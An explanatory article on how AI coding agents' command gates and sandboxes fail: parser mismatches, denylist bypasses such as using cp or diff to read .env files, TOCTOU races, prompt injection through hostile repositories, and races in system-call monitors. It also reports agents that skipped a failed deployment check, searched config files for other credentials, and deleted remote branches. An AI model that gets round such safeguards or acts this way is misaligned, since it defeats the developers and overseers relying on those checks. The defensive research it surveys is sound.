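# Sandbox escape, time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaws and command-validation bypass in AI agent tool execution

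## How an agent's command reaches the machine

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the requests it generates. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode work on a developer's computer, where they read and edit project files and run commands in a terminal. An agent that can install a library can also delete a home directory, so these products put safeguards between the model and the machine. One kind of safeguard checks a request before it runs. Another, the sandbox, limits which files, network addresses and system functions a running program can reach. Both kinds have failed in practice, for different reasons, and fixing one failure often does not fix another.

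### From tool call to effect

Suppose a developer asks an agent to check that a change to a JavaScript project has broken nothing, and the agent tries to run the project's tests. The command for this is usually `npm test`. The model cannot run the command itself because it only produces text. Instead, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the shell tool and supplies the command and a short description, such as "Run the test suite", as input.

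The tool call goes to the harness, the software around the model that checks and executes its tool calls. The harness is ordinary program code. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the harness enforces the permission rules, and an instruction in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the harness allows. The command gate is the part of the harness that allows a proposed command, refuses it, or asks for approval. If no rule covers `npm test`, Claude Code in its manual mode shows the developer the command and waits. The developer can approve it once, refuse it, or tell Claude Code to stop asking about commands that begin with `npm test`. The last option saves a rule that normally applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository (the project's folder and its recorded history).

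After approval, the harness passes the command to a shell, a program that reads a line of text, replaces any abbreviations and variables in it with their values, and starts the programs that the line names. Here the shell starts npm, which becomes a process, meaning a running program with its own memory and a user identity inherited from whatever started it. The npm process opens a file called `package.json`, finds the line under "test", and passes it to another shell. That shell starts a test program, which may start dozens more processes. The gate received only the words `npm test`, and everything that ran after npm started came from files in the project.

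No process touches the disk or the network directly. The kernel, the core of the operating system, does that, and a process has to ask for it by making a system call: a request to open a file, write to it, connect to an address or start another program. On each request for a file the kernel checks whether the user behind the process has permission. It does not check whether a test suite has any business with that file. Since the tests run as the developer, they can read the developer's private keys as easily as the test data. Security engineers call this ambient authority, permission that a process holds merely by running as a certain user, without naming it in the request. (A capability, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and grants specific rights to it, is the main alternative.)

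A symbolic link is a small file that holds the path of another file, and a process that opens the link normally opens that other file. If `results/latest.log` is a symbolic link, a test that writes to it may change a file in a different folder. The association between a name and the object it refers to at a given moment is called a binding, and it can change. Claude Code's own file tools therefore check both the path the model requested and the file it resolves to. An allow rule must match both, while a deny rule needs to match only one. When the tool then opens the file, it confirms that the path still resolves to the same file as it did during the check. These checks do not cover a test script that opens files itself.

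When the tests finish, the harness returns their printed output to the model, which uses it to choose its next tool call. Any text that a test printed can therefore influence that choice.

### The three-list gate

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual command gate as three lists. The gate always refuses commands that match a pattern on the denylist, and runs those that match a pattern on the allowlist without asking. All other commands go to the ask list, where an evaluator decides whether to run them. The evaluator is usually the user, though some products now use a second language model.

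Products resolve conflicting rules differently. Suppose a developer writes one rule to ask before any use of the version-control program git, and another to allow the harmless `git status`. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so it asks before running `git status`. Codex also asks, because it applies the most restrictive matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. An agent tool from Docker checks the lists in the order deny, allow, ask, so it runs the command without a prompt. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, according to its *Permissions* page, so the result depends on which rule the developer wrote second. OpenCode's agents also start from a base policy that allows nearly everything and asks mainly about reading `.env` files, which often contain passwords. Moving a set of rules from one product to another can therefore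 weaken the protection without any visible sign.

### Why the ask list weakens

The ask list is supposed to catch whatever the rule-writer did not foresee, but it works only if the user reads the prompts. Chen and Lin doubt that users do, citing Anthropic's figure that they accept 93% of approval requests. Anthropic originally reported the figure in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic gives no sample size or period for the 93%. It later put the rate at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

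A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests resemble `npm test` and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. An experiment that Anthropic reported alongside the newer figure provides better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in what looked like a coding study, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, a decline consistent with fatigue. Anthropic's model-based approver, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

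Anthropic ran this comparison to justify making auto mode the default on several of its plans, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless, but they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The exact percentages may not apply to a developer protecting a production database. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to these conditions, since they were the same at the start.

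Users also deliberately turn off approval prompts for some or all commands. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules allow an interpreter such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts.

Chen and Lin conclude that the ask list largely becomes a second allowlist and that the denylist ends up providing most of the protection. That seems right for a harness with no sandbox and a human approver. A model acting as the approver does not tire, but Chen and Lin point out that it can hallucinate and that an attacker can craft text to mislead it.

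### Where harmful commands come from

How much this matters depends on which commands the agent submits. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it may be overeager, it may misjudge how far the damage would spread, someone may have hijacked it, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own.

Hijacking usually means prompt injection, in which the model treats text the agent reads as an instruction from its user. A language model takes in the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts carry authority. A file in the project might contain a line asking the reader to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation", and a model may comply even though a developer would find the request odd.

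A hostile repository can do the same through its documentation, or more directly through the commands it defines. `npm test` runs whatever the repository's author wrote under "test" in `package.json`, but a developer who approves it sees the same two words in a stranger's project as in their own. A repository can also carry settings for the agent itself. Claude Code applies a project's deny and ask rules at once, because they can only restrict, but it holds back the allow rules until the user has accepted a dialog saying that they trust the folder. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) records two flaws in Claude Code, both now fixed, that let an untrusted repository act before the user had accepted the dialog.

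The remaining source of unwanted commands is the agent itself, with no attacker involved. Anthropic's internal incident log records one agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that attempted migrations against a production database. Rashidi's survey cites measurements in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting.

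Chen and Lin assume the worst of these cases in their threat model. Their adversary has no direct access to the machine but can dictate which commands the agent proposes, and knows every rule in the gate. This knowledge is realistic because developers often store the rule lists in the repository alongside the code. Designers of a gate therefore cannot assume that a request is benign.

Anthropic's log suggests that an overeager model trying to finish a task can look much like an adversary hunting for gaps in a denylist. In one case, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In another, the agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Both agents were looking for another way to finish their tasks, with no attacker directing them.

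This problem is older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, examined machines shared by users with different security clearances. Anderson wrote that the designers of commercial systems had assumed a friendly environment, so their controls were there "to contain accidents or errors" and offered no adequate defence against a user who set out to defeat them. A denylist that stops a mistyped deletion is the same kind of control. It may be well worth having, provided nobody relies on it to stop an attacker.

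### Judging a request and limiting a process

A teaching slide from UT Austin reduces the choice to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? The command gate controls when the agent must ask, and process isolation limits what it can touch. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces those limits on a running process, whatever command started it.

When an agent runs `npm test`, the gate checks the command once, before it runs. A sandbox applies to the npm process and every process descended from it, including those not mentioned in the request. If the test script tries to read the developer's private keys, the gate can't stop it because the check is already over, but a sandbox that excludes the folder with the keys will still block the read. Anthropic therefore warns that a rule about shell commands is not a security boundary around the program it names, and refers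 readers who need one to the sandbox.

The sandbox, too, can miss harmful commands, because it has no record of what the user wanted. It would allow an agent to delete half the source files in the project folder. Only a check that compares the agent's request with the user's intention could reject the deletion.

The permission check and the sandbox also affect each other. When its sandbox is on, Claude Code by default runs sandboxed commands without a prompt unless a more specific ask rule applies, so it relies on the sandbox instead of approval for each command. In Codex, a command that matches an "allow" rule runs outside the sandbox, so a careless allow rule removes both the prompt and the containment.

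The classic standard for either guard is the reference monitor, which came out of Air Force work in the early 1970s. A reference monitor mediates every attempt by a person or program to reach protected information, and it has to meet three requirements.

- Programs must have no way around it; every access invokes it.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

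Anderson's remarks on "tiger teams", groups hired to break into a system, explain why the last requirement is needed. Such a team can reveal flaws, but if it finds none, the system's security is still unknown.

A command gate does poorly by this standard. It checks each tool call once and does not check the processes that follow. Its rules are stored in files on the same machine, where a process running with the developer's full authority may be able to change them. To judge shell commands well, it also has to interpret the shell's language, which is a large task. Kernel-enforced limits come closer, because a process cannot open a file without a system call, but they also fall short. The University of Vermont cautions its Claude Code users that the sandbox does not govern the harness's built-in file-reading tool, and a general-purpose kernel has millions of lines of code, far more than anyone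 can verify completely.

### Three kinds of failure

A validation gap is a difference between what a check examined and what the machine then does. For example, a developer approves `npm test`, and the script it runs deletes files. Nothing changed between approval and execution. The check missed the deletion because it examined only the script's name, and more time to decide would not have helped.

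In a time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, the check may be sound, but what was checked changes before it is used. Suppose the developer opens `package.json`, finds the test script harmless and approves the command. Another process then rewrites the script before npm reads the file, so npm runs a script the developer didn't approve. The interval between the check and the use is called the race window. The standard remedy is an atomic operation, which combines the check and the use in one step so that nothing can change between them.

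The remaining failure is a sandbox escape, in which activity inside a sandbox causes any effect that the sandbox was meant to prevent. For example, the tests might be allowed to write only to the project folder but still cause a file elsewhere to change. The cause may be a bug in the kernel, a setting that allows more access than its author realised, or a program outside the sandbox that acts on something the tests left behind.

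Developers who mistake one of these failures for another will fix the wrong thing. Parsing shell commands more accurately does not prevent a race between check and execution, making the check atomic does not help if it examines the wrong text, and neither change fixes a flaw in the sandbox. Researchers have mostly studied these failures separately. Rashidi sorts 39 papers on the security of agent execution into 17 categories, with separate ones for fragile policies, races and isolation, and finds that papers in one category rarely cite those in another.

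## Why the text of a command does not settle what it does

A command gate usually checks a line of text before the shell turns it into something the operating system can run. Bash, the usual shell on Linux, replaces parts of the line with other values, splits some words and removes some punctuation before determining which program to run. Many validation gaps arise because the gate has to predict the result of these changes from the original line.

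### From a line to an action

The command `echo` prints its arguments, so `echo hello world` prints "hello world". If the shell variable `greeting` holds the word `hello` and the only file in the current folder is called `world`, the line `"echo" $greeting w*` also prints "hello world".

Bash first splits the line into words at the spaces, keeping quoted text together, and looks for characters that mark something to replace. Under The Open Group's shell standard, an unquoted dollar sign or backtick can open a substitution, and the shell processes any substitutions nested inside it in the same way. Bash then makes the replacements in the fixed order given in *Shell Expansions*, a page of GNU's Bash manual. It expands braces first, then home-directory abbreviations, variables, arithmetic and embedded commands from left to right. Word splitting, filename expansion and quote removal come last.

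| Step | Words after the step |
|---|---|
| Splitting the line | `"echo"`, `$greeting`, `w*` |
| Replacing variables | `"echo"`, `hello`, `w*` |
| Word splitting | no change, since `hello` contains no space |
| Filename expansion | `"echo"`, `hello`, `world` |
| Quote removal | `echo`, `hello`, `world` |

After Bash expands a command, the first remaining word is the command's name and the others are its arguments, according to the Bash Reference Manual's *Simple Command Expansion*. Linuxtopia's *Command-line processing* gives the order in which Bash looks up that name: user-defined functions, commands built into the shell, and finally files in the folders listed in the `PATH` variable. The command receives only the expanded words, so `echo`, for example, has no access to the variable or the quotes that produced its input, as the Bash Hackers Wiki's *Expansions and substitutions* points out.

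Small differences in quoting change the arguments a command receives. If the variable `greeting` holds `hello there`, `echo $greeting` passes two arguments and `echo "$greeting"` passes one. If the variable is empty, the unquoted `$greeting` disappears from the line, while the quoted `"$greeting"` leaves an empty argument, according to GNU. Some substitutions also run programs. In `echo $(date)`, Bash runs `date` first and puts its output into the line, so a gate that classifies the whole line as an `echo` misses `date`.

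Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, described shell expansion in a mathematical model precise enough to run as a shell. They call expansion "simultaneously part of the shell's power and part of its danger". Their model takes the state of the operating system as an input because the expansion of `w*` depends on which files are in the folder. The same command can therefore do different things on different days, and it can also have the same effect as a command written differently.

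### Two parsers, one string

To do better than matching raw text, a gate needs a parser, a component that breaks the line into commands and words. In all eight coding agents that Li (2026) examined in *ParseGap*, the gate parses the command in its own way and, if it approves, hands the original string to a shell, which parses it again. If the two parsers place the boundaries between commands differently, the gate has approved something other than what runs. Li notes that researchers have long studied the same kind of mismatch in network intrusion detection and in HTTP request smuggling, where two servers differ on where one web request ends.

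To find such disagreements, Li ran each test command through a product's unmodified checker and, separately, through Bash in an isolated container that recorded which programs started and which files changed. A command counted against the checker only if the checker allowed it and Bash then did something the policy prohibited. Some disagreements came from simplified, home-made parsing rules, but better parsers did not rule them out. Li reports an unrepaired defect in a shared parsing library that can hide a second command from two of the products.

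The mismatch can also arise inside a single product. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate in which two components followed different quoting conventions, so neither handled a semicolon inside quotes. Jing found this with a purpose-built set of test cases, after 313 cases inherited from an earlier study had missed it.

Some command paths add another parser after the gate. To run a command on a remote machine or in a container, software often inserts the model's text into a longer, quoted shell command, so another shell expands it too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuoteBench*, measured the effect on 56 small tasks, such as writing an exact piece of text to a file. They ran each model's command directly, then ran the identical command through one extra shell layer without adding the escape marks that tell a shell to take characters literally. Success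 fell by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points across eight model configurations. Of the 415 commands that worked directly, 292 failed through the extra layer. Success fell by 28.6 to 57.1 points even on the 14 control tasks, whose data contained nothing awkward.

These were correctness failures, and the experiment included no attacker or gate. But the commands were identical in each pair of runs, so the extra parser alone accounts for the change. A gate therefore cannot reliably determine what a command will do without accounting for how many shells will process it. The harness may not detect the failure afterwards, because between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failing runs reported success to the operating system.

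### What the name leaves out

Even if the gate and the shell parse a command into the same words, the gate can still be wrong about what the command does. For example, `uniq` removes repeated lines from text and prints the result, but if it is given a second filename, it writes the result to that file instead. A gate that allows every `uniq` command on the assumption that the tool only inspects text also allows it to overwrite files. Similarly, `sort` can save its output to a file, `find` can delete the files it finds, and several search and text tools have options that start other programs.

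Environment variables are named values that a process inherits from the program that started it. `PATH`, for example, determines which file on the disk a command name refers to, and other variables tell a tool where to write a log or which file to load its options from. A command line can set a variable for a single command by placing the assignment before the command name. Bash puts the assignment aside and takes the next word as the command. A gate that correctly does the same may fail to check the assignment, even though it can change what the command does.

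Configuration files can change what a command does without changing its text. Git reads settings stored with the repository, and some of them name helper programs that Git runs to filter files or display differences. `git status` can therefore start a program that appears nowhere in the command. Similarly, `npm test` runs the test script defined in `package.json`.

An allowlist of "safe" names thus fails for the same reason as a denylist. Both filter commands by name, but the harm comes from what a command does. A denylist omits commands that can cause the forbidden effect, and an allowlist includes commands that can cause it with the right arguments, variables or settings. Every checker in Li's study approved some harmful commands built entirely from tools on a read-only allowlist.

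An allowlist is easier to repair than a denylist, however, because whoever writes it has to consider only the programs on it, not every program on the machine and any installed later. Li's read-only policy names 18 inspection tools along with `find`, `sed` and a few Git commands, few enough for one person to study every option of each.

### When a list blocks an operation

Chen and Lin define the denylist problem formally. A deny-rule is a function that takes a command and its arguments and returns true if the command should be refused, and false otherwise. A denylist is a set of these rules, and it refuses a command if any rule returns true. An operation is defined by its effect, as a function from one state of the machine, such as the contents of its files, to another. A command performs an operation if running it changes the machine's state in the way the function specifies.

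With these terms, the relation between a list and an operation on a given machine can take three forms:

- The list *blocks* an operation if it refuses at least one command that performs it.
- It *fully blocks* the operation if it blocks it and refuses every command, with every choice of arguments, that performs it.
- It *incompletely blocks* the operation if it refuses at least one such command but lets another through. Chen and Lin call the command that gets through a bypass.

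Their running example is a public project's denylist, meant to keep an agent away from the project's `.env` files. Its six rules refuse `cat`, `head`, `tail`, `less`, `more` and `grep` whenever `.env` appears in the arguments. All six commands can print a file's contents, but blocking them only partly prevents an agent from printing a `.env` file, because other commands can do the same. `cp`, which copies files, can copy one to the screen, and `diff`, which compares two files, prints the whole of one when the other is empty.

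`cat` and `cp` both work as documented here. They make different system calls, but both leave the file's contents in the agent's output. The definitions therefore treat them as the same operation, which a rule that matches the command's text can't do.

Chen and Lin's definitions depend on what a list's author wanted, which they infer from the list itself. If a rule refuses one way of performing an operation, they assume the author wanted to prevent the operation. That seems safe for the `.env` list, where six rules all suggest the same intent. It is less safe for a single rule that someone added after one annoying incident, perhaps only to discourage a habit. An advantage of the condition is that it excludes operations the author never addressed. No rule in the example mentions the project's `README`, so an agent that reads it has not bypassed the list.

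Whether a list fully blocks an operation also depends on the machine, because the list must cover every command available there that can perform the operation. Installing a new text editor can make a complete list incomplete. An agent that is allowed to write and run scripts can add its own commands, and a list written beforehand will not contain their names.

### What no filter can decide

Chen and Lin require only that a deny-rule always return a verdict, which is easy because the rule compares text with a pattern. Predicting what a command will do is much harder when the command contains a program. Python, Bash and AWK all accept programs as arguments. AWK, a text-processing tool found on every Unix-like system, has a small language that is Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation.

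In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. Rice's theorem applies to what a program does rather than how its text looks.

Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program will delete a file called `notes.txt`. Take any program P that only calculates and never touches a file, and write a second program that runs P and then deletes `notes.txt`. The second program deletes the file if and only if P finishes, so by judging it, the filter would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the filter cannot exist.

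A filter that gives an answer for every program must therefore refuse some harmless programs or admit some harmful ones. Its designer can choose which kind of mistake it makes. For example, a filter that refuses all Python code never admits harmful Python code, but it also refuses every useful Python script. The theorem does not establish how common the mistakes must be. Real computers have finite memory, so whether a program is harmful is computable in principle on any one machine, but no known method can compute it for all programs in a practical amount of time.

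The `.env` list failed because its author left out `cp`, not because of Rice's theorem. Nothing about `cp` is undecidable in this case, and its manual describes what it does with its two arguments. The theorem matters for tools that accept programs, where a longer list would not help.

The best reply is that a gate can accept only a small command grammar instead of arbitrary programs, with a fixed set of tools, fixed options for each, and no loops or embedded scripts. Every request then has a finite structure that a check can examine in full. For example, the check can determine whether `uniq` with a single filename will write to a file. Such a gate still refuses many harmless commands, as the theorem suggests, but it can give a guarantee for the commands it accepts, provided the tools behave as specified.

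### Parsing better and refusing the rest

The most obvious fix is to make the gate parse commands as the shell does. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that rewrites a command into a standard form without running it, by unwrapping commands nested in other shells, normalising the quoting and decoding simple obfuscation. It then parses the result and scores it on its structure, command type, the paths it touches and its resemblance to known dangerous patterns. Commands with middling scores go to a language model.

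On a test set balanced between harmful and harmless commands, CARE wrongly stopped 0.91% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful commands caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.64%. If the set held equal numbers of each kind, these figures imply that CARE caught about three-quarters of the harmful commands. That would be useful against accidents, but an attacker who can try several phrasings needs only one that CARE misses. Liu and colleagues present CARE as an addition to sandboxing, not a replacement.

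More accurate parsing also does not prevent harm caused by a command's arguments. Li built a gate that interpreted each command only once, which removes disagreements between parsers. An early version without rules for individual tools still permitted 32 of 55 commands that caused harm through a tool's own arguments or variables.

No parser handles every input, so the gate also needs a policy for commands it cannot parse. Jing discovered that a syntax error in a command could leave the gate with an empty list of arguments. The gate found no protected file in the list, so it did not refuse the command. After the fix, a failed parse is reported as an error and the gate refuses the command. Jing's gate also labels pipelines, embedded commands and similar constructs as undecidable instead of guessing at their targets. CARE is more lenient and refuses an unparseable command outright only if it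 contains signs of high risk. This avoids refusing some harmless commands, but it relies on recognising danger in text that could not be parsed.

### Running an argument list without a shell

A harness can remove the second parser. On Linux, the system call `execve` takes the path of a program's file, a list of arguments and a set of environment variables, and starts the program without performing any expansion. If a harness uses it to start the standalone `echo` program with the argument `$greeting`, the program prints `$greeting` unchanged. `execve` also passes semicolons and asterisks in arguments to the program as ordinary characters.

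The drawback is that agents use shell features all the time, for example to pipe one program's output into another. Li's finished gate, ShellPlan, itself handles a limited subset of Bash. It turns the command into a structured plan, checks the plan, and runs the programs in it through `execve`. Rules for each supported tool list the options and number of arguments it may receive, and ShellPlan sends everything else for approval. `uniq`, for example, may have at most one filename. Because ShellPlan executes the plan it checked, a mistake in its imitation of Bash can produce the wrong output without letting an unapproved program through.

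ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 attack commands in Li's tests under read-only policies. This does not prove that no flaws remain, because Li designed ShellPlan and most of the tests, and audits of two earlier versions had found a total of 14 security flaws. The accompanying mathematical proof assumes that the supported tools obey their specifications and that programs and settings outside the project are trustworthy.

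The share of read-only commands that ShellPlan accepted varied a great deal with how the agent wrote them. In one collection, it sent 12 of 161 harmless read-only commands for approval. In recorded sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, it accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps. It accepted none of the 108 read-only steps recorded from another agent, OpenHands, because that agent began every command by changing folder, which ShellPlan does not support. Six frontier models completed all their standard development tasks under ShellPlan, usually by rephrasing refused commands. The number of tasks completed by four smaller models fell from 33 to 18 out of 40.

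If a shell layer has to stay, the harness can still keep it from accidentally changing the command. Li and colleagues found in QuoteBench that escaping the model's text at the point of insertion reproduced the direct result in all 448 pairs of runs, as did writing the command to a temporary script. Both repairs preserve what the model wrote, including anything harmful, so they can supplement a gate but not replace it.

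### Fixing the environment

An argument list does not determine a program's environment variables or configuration files. A harness can give each program a short, fixed set of variables instead of those in the developer's session, but programs that rely on the missing variables may stop working. ShellPlan trusts the inherited variables but lets a command line set only those for language, time zone and display. It also requires every program file to be outside the project folder, so that a file in the project cannot run in place of `sort`.

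Git needs its own check. Before running any Git command, ShellPlan reads the settings of the repository and any nested repositories, and proceeds only if every setting is on an allowlist. Li tested 85 permitted settings with each of nine Git commands and observed no unexpected program in the 765 runs. Any other tool that reads its configuration from the project would need a similar check.

### Replacing commands with typed tools

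A harness can offer typed tools, which are separate operations with named fields, instead of a shell tool that accepts any text. A deletion tool, for example, might have one field for a path. The gate then receives the operation and its target directly. Jing's gate can accept a typed operation with absolute paths, in which case it doesn't have to parse shell syntax.

Typed requests remove the shell's ambiguities, but every part of the harness must still interpret each field the same way. Jing's gate accepted both command strings and typed requests, and the two components that prepared them treated one field differently, so the gate gave opposite verdicts on the same request depending on how it arrived. Models can also fill in the fields wrongly. In a small pilot by Li and colleagues, 11 of 36 programs written with typed operations failed, most often because the model had copied a piece of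 text together with the marks around it.

Typed tools also cover only the operations that their designers thought to include. Coding agents need to build and test software, and a typed tool called `run_tests` would start the same project code as `npm test`. In Li's replay of recorded sessions, when the policy allowed the test runner pytest, 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan admitted had effects that its read-only rules prohibited, and all 44 were pytest runs.

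## Why a passed check can be out of date when the action runs

A gate can interpret a command correctly, down to its arguments and settings, and still approve something other than what runs, because the files it examined may change before the program uses them. Security researchers have known about this kind of flaw since the 1970s, when two studies of operating-system security classed it as a timing problem. The best-known case involves a program that checks a file and then opens it.

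### The file race

Some Unix programs have more authority than the people who start them. A setuid program runs with the privileges of the user who owns the program file, often root, the administrator account that can open any file. If such a program writes to a file that the user names, it has to make sure that the user could have written there without its help. In 1996, Bishop and Dilger, in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, described the usual way of doing this and how it fails. Several versions of the terminal program xterm had the flaw, which arose when xterm logged a session to a file:

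1. The program uses the system call `access` to ask whether the user may write to `/tmp/X`. The name refers to the user's own file, so the kernel returns yes.
2. Another process deletes that file and makes `/tmp/X` a name for the system's password file.
3. The program uses the system call `open` on `/tmp/X`. The kernel looks up the name again, finds the password file, and opens it because the program is running as root.

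The user can now write to the password file through the program. Both system calls worked correctly, but the user could change which file the name referred to between them. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) notes that `access` appeared in Unix in 1979, apparently for exactly this kind of check, and that the FreeBSD and Mac OS X manuals later carried warnings never to use it.

A check can go out of date because a path is only a name, and another process can change which file it refers to. Each time a program uses a path, the kernel starts from the top of the file system and looks up every folder along the way. When a program opens a file, however, the kernel gives it a file descriptor, a number that refers directly to the opened file and that another process can't redirect. Bishop and Dilger therefore distinguish between two kinds of system call pairs. Two calls that both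 use the path may reach different files, but if the first call opens the file and the second uses the resulting descriptor, both reach the same file.

Two conditions must hold before anyone can exploit the flaw. The program must leave an interval between a check and a use that depends on it, and an untrusted user must be able to change the binding during that interval. Bishop and Dilger write the latter condition as a function w, which is true if an untrusted user can change what a name refers to during the interval I. For a file f inside a series of folders d₁ to dₙ, they prove that

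w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f),

where ∨ means "or". One replaceable folder anywhere in the path is enough. For a coding agent without a sandbox, this condition usually holds throughout the project folder, because the agent's processes run with the developer's ambient authority.

By Rice's theorem, no tool can correctly decide for every program whether it contains such a flaw. Bishop and Dilger's prototype scanned the mail program sendmail and reported 24 suspicious pairs of calls. Manual analysis confirmed five, one of which could expose other users' confidential files. The next release of sendmail fixed that flaw by changing a file's permissions through its open descriptor instead of its path, on systems with the necessary system call.

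### The binding condition

The same flaw can occur wherever a program refers to something indirectly. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a general condition for it in their study of agents that operate a web browser. Let s_c be the state of the environment at the check and s_u its state at the use. Bind(a, s) is the object or value that an action a refers to in state s. A TOCTOU flaw occurs when

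s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

A passed check is out of date when the state has changed and the same action now has a different target. A change of state alone is not enough, because web pages and project folders change constantly and most of the changes don't affect the next action.

| Action | Target at the check | Target at the use |
|---|---|---|
| Open `/tmp/X` for writing | The user's own file | The password file |
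| Click a certain point on a web page | A "Continue Reading" button | A "Subscribe Now" button in an overlay that loaded later |
| Run `npm test` | The test script that the developer read | A script that another process has since put in its place |

The target can also be a value, such as a price. Suppose an agent has instructions to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. It reads a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before it clicks the buy button. Confirming that the button is still there would not prevent the purchase, because only the price has changed.

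A web page can change between an agent's check and its action even when no attacker is involved. Jiang and colleagues found an ordinary advertisement on the Forbes homepage that could load over the place where an agent was about to click. A language model may take several seconds to choose each action, and browsers have no standard way for an outside program to freeze the page during that time.

The window between check and action is much shorter in a file race than it can be for an agent. In Dean and Hu's test program, only 15 instructions of ordinary program code separated the two system calls. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap* that an agent also leaves a gap between successive tool calls, for example when it reads a file with one call and acts on the contents with another. Human approval can extend the window to minutes. If a developer reads a test script and then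 saves a rule allowing `npm test`, the window has no fixed end, because the rule may still apply months after someone rewrites the script.

### Repeating the check

Checking again after opening the file may not prevent the file race. Dean and Hu proved that no sequence of checks can reliably prevent it under three assumptions: the program can check the user's permission only through the path, no such check also returns a fixed reference to the file, and the attacker can win every race.

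In the proof, the attacker makes the path refer to a permitted file just before each permission check and to the forbidden file just after it. Every permission check then examines the permitted file, while every other call reaches the forbidden one. The program finds no inconsistency, no matter how it orders its calls.

Dean and Hu then dropped the assumption that the attacker always wins. In their scheme, the program checks the path and opens it, then repeats both steps k more times, each time confirming that it has opened the same file as before. There are now 2k + 2 calls in the sequence and 2k + 1 gaps between them, and the attacker has to switch the binding in every gap. If the attacker wins each race independently with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with a probability of about

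p^(2k+1).

If p is 0.1, an attacker facing no extra rounds succeeds one time in ten. One extra round lowers the probability to 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Seven rounds, which Dean and Hu thought adequate for most purposes, lower it to 0.1¹⁵, or one in a thousand trillion. A million attempts took tens of hours on their machines, so an attacker facing seven rounds could not expect to succeed within a lifetime.

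The value of p was realistic for the attack Dean and Hu had built. Against a single check, the attack succeeded 117,573 times in a million attempts on a machine with two processors, and 14 times in a million on one of the single-processor machines. They also added random pauses to the program to make the races easy to win. The attack then succeeded in 99,992 of 100,000 attempts with no extra rounds, but in only 550 with five.

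Dean and Hu recognised that an attacker who could synchronise with the program would bring p close to 1, and called this the greatest threat to their scheme. They recommended adding random delays so that the attacker could not predict when to act.

A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues showed in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, which has the same main title as Dean and Hu's paper, that an attacker did not need to predict anything. They gave the program paths that took the kernel a long time to look up, so the program paused in the middle of each call. They also used side effects of the lookups to detect when each call had begun, so their attack could wait for the program however long the random delays lasted.

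With seven extra rounds, the attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. With a thousand rounds, it still succeeded in 83 of 100 trials on Linux. An attacker with the same chance of winning each race would need a chance above 99.99% to win 2,001 in a row that often. Borisov and colleagues also tested a variant with 100 rounds in which the program chose at random whether to check or open the file at each step. The attack succeeded in between 19 and 88 of 100 trials, depending on the operating system.

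Dean and Hu's arithmetic was correct, but p depended on the attacker as well as the machine. Their experiments measured p for attackers who did not control how long the program's calls took. An attacker who supplies the path can influence those times, so adding rounds protects much less than the formula suggests.

### Monitors outside the kernel

A related race affects monitors that inspect a program's system calls from outside the kernel. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes the problems he and his colleagues met while building Janus, a sandbox based on such a monitor. When a program in Janus tries to open a file, a kernel component pauses the call and notifies a separate policy program, which examines the request and returns its decision. If the policy program allows the call, the kernel proceeds with it.

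A call to open a file contains a pointer to the path, which is the address in the program's memory where the path's text is stored. The monitor reads the text at that address and approves it, and then the kernel reads the same address again. Between the two reads, another thread of the program (a part that runs at the same time and uses the same memory) can replace the text, so the kernel opens a different path from the one the monitor approved.

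Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) demonstrated races of this kind in three monitoring systems, GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG. The races let a program gain forbidden privileges or hide its actions from an audit log. Watson told The Register (2007) that these races require memory shared between the parties. Single-processor machines are also vulnerable, according to his summary of the work on Light Blue Touchpaper, *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007). He blamed the vulnerabilities on a long-standing assumption that system calls are atomic.

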